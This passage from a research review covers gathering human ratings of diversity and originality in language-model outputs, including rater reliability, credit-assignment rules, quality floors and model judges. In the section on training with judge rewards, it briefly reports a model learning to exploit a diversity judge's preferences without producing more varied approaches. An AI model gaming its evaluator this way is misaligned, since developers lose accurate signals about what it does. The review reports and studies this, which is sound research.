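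The definition made little difference in Jain and colleagues' study, whereas naming the attribute greatly changed the results for images. This is probably because Albuquerque and colleagues deliberately built sets in which one attribute varied and another did not. Many of the pairs in Jain and colleagues' study were also easy to judge. Raters agreed 99% of the time on questions with a single correct answer, but 74% of the time on creative writing, which had only 15 pairs.

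Differences between answers can be defined more clearly in mathematics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked annotators with engineering-related degrees whether two correct solutions used the same approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates in place of classical geometry. Two annotators labelled each of 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them, and the researchers settled the rest.

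A model judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85% of pairs. It differed from people on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed, so it differed from the researchers' rulings on 10 of the 16 disputed pairs. A model judge may be good enough for clear cases, but it is a poor way to settle disputed ones.

| Study | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque and colleagues | Which of two sets of eight images varies more in a named attribute | alpha above 0.8 |
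| Zhang, Peng and Bollegala | Which of two sets of four sentences is more diverse | kappa 0.45 |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Which of two groups of three responses is more diverse | kappa 0.27 |
| Jain and colleagues | Whether two responses are meaningfully different | alpha 0.67 (90% raw) |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether two solutions use the same approach | 80% raw |
| Qiu and colleagues | How alike two responses are in meaning, from 1 to 5 | alpha 0.33 |

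The raw percentages include agreement by chance, so they look better than the other figures. The materials also differ too much to rank the questions from this table. Still, the two lowest figures come from ordinary chatbot responses and from questions that defined "diverse" or "meaning" only loosely. A collector will probably need to ask a specific question, such as how many different comic premises a set of jokes contains.

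### Reading load and order

The image raters took 32 seconds per comparison on average, but reading two sets of four 250-word stories would take eight minutes at 250 words a minute. A rater would also have to remember the first story well enough to notice that the seventh repeats its plot. Even with images, accuracy fell by 29 points between sets of four and sets of eight when raters did not count.

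Researchers have mostly responded by keeping the task small. Wang, Yang and colleagues chose short outputs to avoid overloading their annotators. For *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), five students judged six samples each, and each sample contained five outputs from every system under comparison. Raters can provide far more labels when they answer narrower questions about pairs. In *GENIE* (2026), four annotators each made 1,500 similarity judgements about separate features such as setting and perspective. Someone collecting data about plots could similarly show raters one-sentence summaries, after checking on a sample that the summaries preserve the differences.

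Model judges are known to be swayed by the order in which they see the sets. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o to pick the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second in 87% of pairs, even though they had randomized the order. They instead had it score each set from 1 to 5 and averaged five runs. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes another remedy, running the comparison in both orders and averaging the scores.

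Zhang, Peng and Bollegala state that the order of the sets does not affect people's judgments, but they report no test of this. The repeated pairs in Qiu and colleagues' study do not test it either, because raters judged how alike two responses were and did not choose between them. A collector can easily check by randomising which set appears on the left, showing some comparisons twice with the sides swapped, and counting how often the answer changes. The responses within each set should also be in random order, since raters may treat the first version they read as the original and later ones as copies.

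### Dividing a set's score among its responses

Training raises or lowers the probability of individual responses, so a developer who has a score for a set must turn it into credit for each response. Suppose the set is {A, A, A, B}, where each A is a version of the mugging pun and B is a joke about cold brew, and the score is the number of distinct ideas, which is 2. There are three common rules for dividing the credit.

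| Rule | Credit for each A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared score | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |

Under the shared rule, every response receives the score of the whole set. A response's marginal contribution is how much the score falls when that response alone is removed. Removing one pun leaves two others, so the score stays at 2, while removing the cold-brew joke lowers it to 1.

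The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine the responses joining the set one at a time in random order, each receiving credit for whatever it adds on arrival. The average over all the orders is its Shapley value:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of responses, v is the score, and the sum runs over every set S of responses that leaves out i, including the empty set. The first pun added to a set contributes an idea, and the later ones contribute nothing. Each of the three puns comes first a third of the time, so each gets 1/3. The cold-brew joke always adds an idea, so it gets 1.

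In this set, the shared score rewards the third copy of the pun as much as the only cold-brew joke. Marginal contribution gives every copy of the pun zero credit, although removing all three would remove an idea from the set. The Shapley value credits the pun as one idea and splits that credit among its copies.

Over many sets, the scoring rules differ less than they seem to. Suppose the model writes sets of four independent responses, with a 75% chance that each is the pun and a 25% chance that it is the cold-brew joke. With a shared score, the cold-brew joke earns 1.98 on average and the pun earns 1.58, a gap of 0.41. With marginal contributions, the cold-brew joke earns a point only when the other three are all puns (probability 0.75³ = 0.42), and the pun only when the other three are all cold-brew jokes (0.25³ = 0.02), so the gap is again 0.41. With Shapley values, it is 0.35. All three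 rules make the rarer joke more common, and the gap closes once the model writes both equally often.

The difference is how much noise the model must average out. *CASI* (2026), which studies models that issue several search requests together, makes the same point that a shared reward gives the right direction on average but does not show which member of the set earned it.

Noise in how credit is assigned can matter in practice. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to offer several candidates at once and scored each set by its best member. For film recommendations based on a user's viewing history, the average score on a five-point scale was 4.14 with Shapley credit, 3.71 with a shared score and 3.55 when only the best candidate earned credit. The order was the same for code, with 51%, 47% and 42% of problems solved. This is evidence that dividing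 credit by contribution helps, but not that it widens range, because a second good idea doesn't raise the score of a set judged by its best member.

Some developers deliberately share credit across a set. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the set's average reward by a measure of its diversity and gives every member the result, so an unusual attempt can gain credit before it earns a high reward itself. *Poly-EPO* (2026) also credits all members equally and rules out leave-one-out calculations, which would make the credit individual. *SPIRAL* (2026) falls between shared and individual credit. It scores many subsets and credits each response with the average score, relative to a baseline, of the subsets that contain it. Applied to the six pairs in {A, A, A, B}, this method puts each pun 1/6 below the average and the cold-brew joke 1/2 above it. Their Shapley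 values differ from the average of the four by the same amounts.

The question put to raters determines which rules a collector can use to divide a set's score among its responses. Shapley values need a score for every subset, and a set of four responses has 15 non-empty subsets. *CASI* shows that, for sets of four or more, scores for the full set, the single items and the sets with one item missing are generally not enough. With four responses, those scores leave out the six pairs. Asking raters which of all these subsets they would rather be given would be too expensive to be practical.

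Sorting avoids the problem because once a rater has grouped the four responses by idea, the number of ideas in every subset is known. A response's Shapley value is then one divided by the size of its group. But this rule rewards only difference, so a garbled response in a group of its own would get full credit. Responses therefore have to pass the quality floor first.

### Training on comparisons between sets

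Wang, Zhao and colleagues adapted DPO to learn from a preferred set and a rejected set. Their version takes the score that DPO gives each response, averages it over each set and minimises:

−log σ(average score of preferred set − average score of rejected set)

Every member of the preferred set therefore gets an equal share of the credit. Because a set's score is an average of individual scores, the method cannot represent a preference for variety itself. It favors responses that appear more often in preferred sets than in rejected ones. This encourages variety if the rejected sets mostly contain the model's usual answer. But if half the rejected sets contained only response A, half contained only response B, and every preferred set contained one of each, the effects would cancel out.

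In their experiments, the rejected sets were less varied than the preferred ones. For random numbers, they paired about 3,000 evenly spread sets with uneven ones. On 80% of test prompts, the trained model's choices were more evenly spread than those of a model trained by ordinary DPO, which used single responses drawn from the same sets. On 99% of prompts, ordinary DPO also beat plain fine-tuning. Pairs of single responses can evidently teach a preference for variety if the sets they come from were built to favor it.

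For fiction, the preferred sets came from Llama 3 8B with instructions to cover five genres, and the rejected sets came from the older Llama 2 7B without those instructions. Training on sets of five made the mix of genres somewhat more even than ordinary DPO did. But the preferred stories also came from a better model, so the labels reflected quality as well as range. The researchers decided which sets were preferred by choosing the prompts and models, and no rater compared the sets.

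None of the other methods uses people's judgements of sets either. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) lets the developer choose a diversity criterion. Ai and colleagues used a model judge, software tests and viewers' ratings of single films. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human labels for open-ended responses, but these are ratings of single responses and pairwise preferences. Nobody appears to have trained a language model at scale directly on human judgements of sets.

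Lee and colleagues' results suggest why such judgements would be useful. They had a model judge count the distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. The average was 1.96 before training and 1.76 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It was lower still, between 1.51 and 1.57, after training with three rewards for computed diversity, although results for a smaller model were mixed. When they instead rewarded the judge's assessment of diversity, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences without using a wider range of approaches.

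Even a modest number of human labels could be useful here. Raters could sort sets of four short responses by a named attribute, and developers could use those groups to test a model judge before using it to supply reward. They would need to repeat the test on fresh outputs during training, since a judge that matched human labels at the start may stop matching them once the model has learned which outputs the judge scores highly. A smaller sample of raters could choose which of two sets they would rather receive, to check that people want the variety the judge measures.

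## Scoring originality separately from quality

When raters answer "Which response is better?", they combine judgments of several qualities into one label. A rater who prefers a polished version of the mugging pun to a clumsy joke about cold brew taking a gap year may have disliked the second joke's idea or only its wording, and the label doesn't record which. The same problem arises with original but unpolished poems from base models.

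An overall score can also hide differences between writers. *A Confederacy of Models* (2023) compares stories by people and by 12 language models, using a rubric with a separate item for creativity and originality. That was the only item on which the people outscored every model, but their lead over the best three models was within the margin of error.

Multi-attribute annotation replaces the single verdict with a score for each attribute. It helps with originality only if originality is one of the attributes.

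### What the main datasets ask for

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer because a preference alone does not show what made a response helpful, so a model trained on preferences may learn accidental patterns such as length. Ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness scores. The other 27% is noise plus whatever annotators valued but had no scale for, which may include originality.

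Wang and colleagues deliberately left creativity out of their ratings, although volunteers for Open Assistant had scored it. They reasoned that creativity helps with stories, adds nothing to tasks such as classification, and can do harm in formal business writing. This is a fair reason not to ask about creativity on every prompt, but a collector could still ask on the prompts that call for it. Wang and colleagues still used Open Assistant's creativity scores to train a model that writes to requested attribute levels. By default they requested the maximum for every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to zero.

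*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the same five scales. The successor dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), adds a ranking of each pair of responses. Annotators rank by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and complexity can break ties, and annotators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. The overall score covers any consideration the other scales miss, so originality can influence it, but no one could tell from the data when it had.

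| Dataset | What annotators score | Asks about originality? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | Quality, creativity, humour | Yes, as creativity |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Preference only | No |
| HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same five, plus a ranking | No |

Open Assistant is the exception, but its guidelines, published with *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" in judging quality. Volunteers also scored every reply on every criterion, so the creativity scores cover factual answers as well as stories.

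### Designing the two questions

Data collectors can ask annotators to judge originality and quality on separate scales or in separate comparisons. *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons for images of objects such as chairs and vases, because even one person's absolute scores can be inconsistent. For each pair of images, five annotators with design training chose the more creative one separately for shape, material, texture and overall creativity.

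Comparisons work well for originality, but a collector who wants a quality floor also needs an absolute scale for quality. Bradley–Terry scores are only comparable between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 could mean excellent on one prompt and unreadable on another. Raters could score quality from 0 to 4, or pass or fail each response, and then compare the responses for originality. HelpSteer2's annotators scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which Wang and colleagues found gave better-calibrated scores.

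Quality also needs a definition that fits the task. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) describes separate quality criteria for three tasks, and none of the criteria depends on whether the idea is new. A story ending should develop the existing characters and plot coherently, a poem should follow its instructions and use the requested literary devices, and a proposal for using tools should solve the problem.

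Raters may still give similar scores on separate questions because of the halo effect, in which one impression affects all of a rater's scores. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94. Some correlation is expected, since wrong answers seldom help. But annotators' agreement on each attribute was about 0.79 (weighted kappa). If their errors on the two scales were unrelated, that much disagreement would limit the correlation to roughly 0.79 for one person's scores and 0.92 for averages of three. The actual correlation is higher, so an annotator who was too generous about correctness was probably too generous about helpfulness as well.

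The order of the questions might strengthen or weaken the halo effect. HelpSteer2's guidelines list overall helpfulness first and HelpSteer3-Preference's list it last, but neither paper tests the difference. It seems safest to ask for any overall verdict last and to randomise whether raters judge originality or quality first, so that the collector can measure the effect of order.

A stronger protection is to have different people score originality and quality, although two people then have to read every response. Using a model for one of the scores would be cheaper, but the evidence on model raters is mixed. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, model scores for quality correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no significant correlation between model and human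 scores of human-written stories for novelty, surprise, usefulness or effectiveness. A model might help to find obviously poor responses, but people should judge originality.

Model raters can also show something like a halo effect. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025) had two models score originality and three facets of it, cleverness, uncommonness and remoteness. Showing the models example ratings raised the correlations between their originality scores and the reference scores from 0.60 and 0.67 to 0.74 and 0.76. It also strengthened the correlation between originality and every facet. Example ratings may therefore make scores more accurate overall but less distinct from one another.

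Finally, a collector can pair responses of similar quality. One group of raters scores each response for quality, which should include fluency and coherence as well as correctness. Software then pairs responses to the same prompt whose scores differ by at most half a point and discards those without a close match. A second group of raters says only which response in each pair is more original, which limits how much quality can influence their choice.

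### Three ways to combine the scores

Training usually needs one number per response. If q is quality and o is originality, three simple rules are:

- weighted sum: w₁q + w₂o;
- product: q × o;
- quality floor: o if q is at least some minimum, otherwise 0.

Suppose three coffee jokes are scored from 0 to 4. A mugging pun is polished but familiar, a cold-brew joke is good and fairly original, and a surreal joke is very original but hard to follow. The weighted sum weights quality at 0.8 and originality at 0.2, and the floor is 3.

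| Joke | Quality | Originality | Weighted sum | Product | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging pun | 4 | 1 | **3.4** | 4 | 1 |
| Cold-brew joke | 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 | **2.5** |
| Surreal joke | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | **8** | 0 |

Each rule produces a different winner. The weighted sum trades quality against originality at a fixed rate, which here makes one point of quality worth four of originality. With equal weights, the surreal joke wins instead. A weighted sum can also give credit to a random string of words if raters call it original.

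HelpSteer2 uses a weighted sum to compare responses with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The weights are 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Wang and colleagues chose them by searching for the values that did best on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons. Tuning a weight for originality the same way would probably push it towards zero, because few of those comparisons depend on which response is more original.

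Under the product rule, a response with no quality scores zero, but the ranking depends on where the scales start. On scales from 0 to 4, a response with scores of 4 and 1 ties with one with scores of 2 and 2, since both products are 4. If the same scales are renumbered from 1 to 5, the products become 10 and 9. The product rule therefore makes little sense for Bradley–Terry scores, which have no natural zero.

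The floor is the most direct way to reward originality without rewarding nonsense, but a small rating error near the threshold can take away all of a response's credit. Multiplying originality by the share of raters who pass the response would reduce this problem. If one rater in three passed the surreal joke, it would earn 1.3 points. The simple floor also gives no reason to improve quality beyond the minimum. Giving every response its quality score, and adding originality only for responses above the floor, fixes that. The order in the example stays the same, with totals of 5.5 for the cold-brew joke, 5 for the pun and 2 for the surreal joke.

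Even with a minimum quality threshold, average quality can fall towards that minimum. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that would make its responses more varied, and rejected any prompt whose estimated response quality was below a threshold. On five-point scales scored by a model, diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 and novelty from 1.00 to 3.34, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Novelty meant distance from the unmodified model's usual responses, so the starting score of 1.00 was almost automatic. Chen and colleagues combined the three scores using a harmonic mean, which, like a product, is low whenever any one score is very low.

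### What professional writers marked as novel

Computed novelty would be a cheap substitute for originality ratings if it matched what readers notice. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues tested this with 26 professional writers in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025). The main study used 50 passages of New Yorker fiction and 50 passages on the same subjects by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers read each passage closely and judged whether short expressions in it made sense on their own, made sense in context (which the researchers call pragmaticality), and were novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria.

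The researchers also computed n-gram novelty, which is high when a sequence of words is rare or absent in the trillions of words used to train the models. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. About 91% of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions were still negative, but this is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because writers marked only about 7% of the preselected expressions as novel.

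N-gram novelty also doesn't capture originality that comes from context. A writer judged one story's line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative for its physical imagery and foreshadowing, although it is made of common word sequences. About a quarter of the expressions judged creative had below-average n-gram novelty.

The more unusual the models' wording was, the less likely it was to make sense in context. A rise of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty lowered the odds that an expression made sense by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, but made no detectable difference for the human authors. In a small follow-up with five passages from each model, the odds of an expression being judged creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for humans. In one GPT-5 passage, a character whispered blessings in a way that "embarrassed the chairs". The phrase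 scored high for n-gram novelty, but a writer judged that it made no sense in context. Rewarding n-gram novelty directly would encourage lines like this.

Saakyan and colleagues then asked whether novelty and pragmaticality predict which text people prefer. GPT-5, rather than the writers, counted the novel and out-of-place expressions in each text. In 450 comparisons by three expert writers, the text with more novel expressions tended to win (odds ratio 1.88), while out-of-place expressions made no detectable difference. In 450 comparisons by members of the public, novelty had a weaker effect that just missed statistical significance (odds ratio 1.24), and texts with more out-of-place expressions were clearly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.77).

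The experts' apparent indifference to whether a phrase made sense is probably due to the judge, GPT-5, which was much worse at finding the out-of-place expressions that writers had marked than at finding the novel ones. The experts also compared human writing with model writing, while the public compared writing from two models, so the two results may differ because of the texts as well as the readers. Still, neither group seems to dislike novelty itself.

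### What reward models miss when quality is similar

If ordinary preference labels carry enough information about originality, reward models trained on them should recognise good creative writing without separate scores. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs covering poetry, fiction, advertising and other genres. Twenty models wrote the responses, and software removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative and publishable. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and the scores differed by at least a point.

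Four standard reward models, which give each response a numerical score, picked the better response in a pair 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning did better, averaging about 65% across English and Chinese, but their results varied widely. The headline figure of 81.8% is one model's score on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. Training a reward model to reason evidently worked well in one case, but reasoning alone does not guarantee that a model will judge writing well.

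The preferred English responses in the benchmark averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched on length. Some of the best model's success may therefore come from favouring longer text. One of the four standard models was built to judge mathematics. Its English results match those of another reward model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error and makes the 52.7% average uncertain.

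The annotators' single score also mixes originality with style, structure and fit to the prompt, so a model that fails on this benchmark may still be able to detect originality. But when the writing has no obvious errors, most of these models can barely distinguish creative from competent work, which suggests that a collector should not expect an existing reward model to supply originality scores.

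### Whether raters can keep the two apart

Existing data suggest that an originality score adds information to a quality score. Creativity and quality correlated at 0.34 in Open Assistant, so one score explains only about 12% of the variance in the other, compared with 89% for correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. West and Potts found almost no correlation between originality and overall preference in their small set of poems. Some people object that raters can't separate originality from quality, because a fresh idea makes a story better and bad telling makes its idea seem worse. These correlations don't support the strong version of that objection, in which the originality score would only duplicate the quality score.

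The low correlation for Open Assistant may partly reflect noise. If raters often disagree about originality, random errors will make the measured correlation weaker than the real one, while a halo effect would make it stronger. The prompts also include factual questions, where creativity has little to do with quality, so the correlation for stories alone could be quite different.

Saakyan and colleagues collected writers' marks on short expressions in fiction. Writers marked 3% of the novel expressions as nonsensical and 5% as out of place, compared with at least 3% and 8% of all expressions. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that making sense is largely a precondition for being judged novel, but these rates are close to what we would expect if writers judged novelty independently of sense and fit.

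People can also rate ideas higher on one desirable quality and lower on another. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), raters found language models' ideas more original and more useful than people's, but less feasible. When Han and colleagues asked designers to rate overall creativity, the ratings correlated more strongly with those for shape (0.84) than with those for material (0.65) or texture (0.58). The separate questions therefore captured judgements that the overall rating partly hid.

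A separate originality score is worth having if it contains information that the quality score lacks, even if the two are correlated. A collector can check this in a pilot where two groups of raters score the same 200 responses for both attributes. The collector then calculates the correlation between originality and quality twice, first with both scores from the same raters, then with originality from one group and quality from the other. If the results were 0.7 and 0.4, much of the first correlation would come from the halo effect, and using different raters for each attribute would be worth the extra reading. If both were about 0.8, the raters would be treating the two questions as nearly the same, and the collector should rewrite the definitions or compare originality only within pairs of similar quality.

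## How reliable originality ratings are and how many raters they need

An originality score is useful only if other raters would give the response roughly the same score. Researchers call this property reliability. Suppose a rater's score is

X = T + E

where T is the average score that the response would get from all suitable raters, and E is this rater's departure from it. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from T:

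reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

A reliability of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses, and the rest comes from raters' individual tastes, moods and lapses of attention.

Researchers usually estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), calculated from responses that several people have scored. A single-rater ICC describes one person's scores, while an average-rater ICC describes the mean of a whole panel and is higher. Either can measure consistency or absolute agreement. If one rater always scores two points above another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement isn't. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, because a gap between them reveals that some raters are systematically stricter. Strictness cancels out if the same person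 scores both responses in a pair. If different people score them, the more original response can lose because it went to the stricter rater.

Scores can be reliable without being valid, that is, without measuring originality. Raters who all reward length would agree closely, so their scores would be reliable but invalid. The same is true of raters who share a typicality bias. Adding raters averages out the errors that differ from person to person but not the errors they share, so a panel of a hundred could give very reliable scores that favour clichés.

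### The consensual assessment technique

Psychologists have collected creativity ratings for decades, most often with the consensual assessment technique (CAT), which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Amabile argued that people who know a field share an unspoken sense of what is creative in it, so a product is creative to the extent that they independently agree it is. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) lists the technique's rules. Judges should have experience in the field and work alone, without training, discussion or a shared rubric. Each sees the items in a different random order and scores them relative to one another, so they compare a student's painting with other students' paintings, not with Picasso's. When the task is new, judges also score qualities such as technical skill, so that researchers can check that creativity is distinct from them. If agreement is high enough,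 conventionally at least 0.70, the researchers average the scores.

The average is more reliable than any one judge's scores, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, reliability is 0.46 with two raters (0.6/1.3), 0.68 with five (1.5/2.2) and 0.81 with ten (3/3.7). The gains shrink quickly, and reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are unrelated.

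Solving the formula for the reliability of a single rater lets us compare panels of different sizes. The figures for poems below come from a study that Cseh and Jeffries describe. The others come, in order, from *Measuring creative imagery abilities*, *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists* and *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*.

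| Task | Raters | Reliability of the average | One rater (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 10 poets | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Poems | 106 students | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Poems | 10 students | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Drawings | 4 trained judges | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Drawings | 3 students with 20 hours' training | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Unusual uses for objects | 4 raters with a defined scale | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Readers can check the calculation for the first set of drawings using the correlations between pairs of judges, which ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 and averaged 0.70. The three highest figures all come from drawings or very short answers, and from raters who had training or a written definition, which Amabile's rules discourage. Reliability for stories rated by untrained people will probably be closer to that for the poems.

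### Criticisms of the technique

The poem ratings also show how a high reliability figure can mislead. The 106 students appear to agree better than the poets only because there were so many of them. Cseh and Jeffries warn that large panels may inflate consensus, and cite advice that five to ten judges are usually enough. The figure of 0.94 means that the average of the 106 students' scores is reliable, not that the students agreed with one another. Researchers can prevent this misreading by reporting the single-rater figure beside the panel's, as *Generative AI configurations across creative phases* does for three expert judges of student art.

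Cseh and Jeffries also found that researchers vary the procedure widely and often leave out details that could affect the results. Rating scales range from three to ten points, usually without a stated reason. In one dataset, each judge apparently scored about 3,564 responses, although Cseh and Jeffries know of no study that tests how many items a judge can compare. Because the scores are relative to a sample, a 4 in one batch may not mean the same as a 4 in another. This matters little for preference pairs, which compare responses to the same prompt, but it makes the scores unsuitable for setting an absolute quality floor.

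The consensual assessment technique defines creativity as whatever the judges agree on, so there is no outside standard for checking them. Two panels can each be reliable and still measure somewhat different things. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) compared expert and novice ratings of students' short fiction and found a correlation of only 0.71. Agreement within a panel therefore can't settle whose idea of originality the model should learn, and the people collecting the data have to decide.

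### Why one training pair needs a better label

Psychologists usually want to know how creative a person is, and they average ratings of many answers by that person. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to answers as well as raters. If single ratings of two answers by the same person correlate at 0.2, the average over 20 such answers has a reliability of 4/4.8 = 0.83. That may be good enough to rank people, even though each answer's score is mostly noise.

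A training pair doesn't benefit from such averaging, because its label depends on the scores of only two responses. The table shows how often the label would be right if one rater's reliability were 0.3 and both true scores and errors were normally distributed. For two responses drawn at random, the chance that the truly more original one gets the higher score is 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π. The last column is for pairs whose true scores are half a standard deviation apart.

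| Raters per response | Reliability | Random pairs labelled correctly | Close pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 68% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 74% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 81% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 86% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 90% | 85% |

Even with ten raters, about one in seven randomly chosen pairs has the wrong label. Pairing responses of similar quality, as the previous section suggested, raises this error rate only if it also makes the paired responses more similar in originality.

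Random rating errors shrink the differences in reward between responses, even though they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula allows for inconsistent raters. In that formula, a response that wins 68% of the time gets a lead of about 0.8, while one that wins 86% of the time gets about 1.8. If a developer adds a noisy originality reward to a cleaner quality reward, originality will have less influence on the model than the chosen weights suggest.

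Using more raters per response also means collecting fewer pairs. 10,000 ratings cover 5,000 pairs with one rater per response, or 1,000 pairs with five. For training, two to five raters per response seems a reasonable compromise. The pairs used to test the reward model should have ten or more raters per response, because even a model that had learned true originality perfectly would agree with single-rater labels on only 68% of random pairs.

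### MuCE: turning creativity tests into preference data

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta et al., 2025) is the largest attempt to reuse psychologists' ratings in this way. Its dataset, MuCE (Multitask Creativity Evaluation), contains over 200,000 human-written responses from more than 30 creativity assessments, collected by asking creativity researchers for data and searching a public repository. Each response had at least two raters, and some had as many as 75. About 43% of the data had never been public, so language models are unlikely to have seen most of it in training.

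The raters came from many separate studies, and some had probably misunderstood the task or answered carelessly. Ismayilzada and colleagues looked for them with judge response theory, which treats each rater as a measuring instrument with its own quirks. In the version they used for the final scores, the chance that a rater gives a response a score of c or higher is

P(score ≥ c) = σ(a × (θ − b_c))

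Here θ is the response's creativity and b_c is the level of creativity above which this rater is more likely than not to give a score of at least c. A strict rater has high values of b_c. The slope a measures how closely the rater's scores follow θ. On a scale with only two scores, a rating provides a² × P × (1 − P) units of information about θ, so a rater with a slope of 2 can provide 16 times as much as one with a slope of 0.5.

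A search program then chose which raters to keep in each study, with a minimum of two. It tried many combinations, kept the most reliable ones, mixed and randomly altered them, and repeated these steps. Ismayilzada and colleagues combined the remaining ratings into one score per response and rescaled each study's scores to run from 10 to 50.

This procedure removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual taste. Someone who consistently loves the surreal jokes that everyone else dislikes will have a low or negative slope, much like someone clicking at random. Choosing raters for their agreement also makes the remaining panel look more reliable than it would on new responses, because some of the agreement was due to chance.

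To make preference pairs, Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only the English responses on which all raters fully agreed. They dropped responses with scores below 20 and required the preferred response to score at least 5 points higher than the other, which reduces the number of labels reversed by noise. This left 42,058 pairs. They acknowledge that requiring full agreement may hide real disagreement that a model should learn about.

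The rule is also more likely to keep responses that few people rated. If each rater has a 70% chance of giving a response its most common score, two raters will both give it 49% of the time, but ten will all give it only 3% of the time. The rule may therefore discard many of the responses with the most ratings. A developer who kept every response, along with the number of raters and the spread of their scores, could give uncertain pairs less weight instead of discarding them.

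The pairs are not independent either, because the same response can appear in up to ten of them. CNCL-Penn-State, a university research group's account, released a file for one of the trained models in which the first six rows appear to have the same preferred answer to a problem about a pizzeria. If raters overrated that answer, all six labels are doubtful. A collector should count distinct responses as well as pairs.

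Only 4% of the pairs in MuCE are stories or essays, while about 40% ask for hypotheses, experiments or research questions. A collector interested in stories would still need new ratings, so MuCE's main value to them may be its method of recording and checking ratings. When Ismayilzada and colleagues, who trained models on MuCE, asked 15 online participants to choose the more creative of two sentence endings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, so individual raters disagree considerably even when they compare responses directly.

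### Whether models can replace the raters

A model judge would save collecting the five or ten human ratings that each response may need. Nik Khah and Bahreini, whose trained judges barely shifted towards predictable stories, found a different problem when they asked about creativity. They put the words of 60 short stories in random order and asked each model whether the intact or scrambled version of each story was "more creative", then repeated the test with "better". The figures are the share of pairs in which the model preferred the intact story.

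| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three trained versions | 47–48% | 97–98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

OLMo-2's trained versions mostly chose whichever text was labeled A. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled text with high confidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that "creative" meant "unusual" for this model, with no minimum of quality. Putting the question in each model's usual chat format made no difference, so the word "creative" seems to be the cause.

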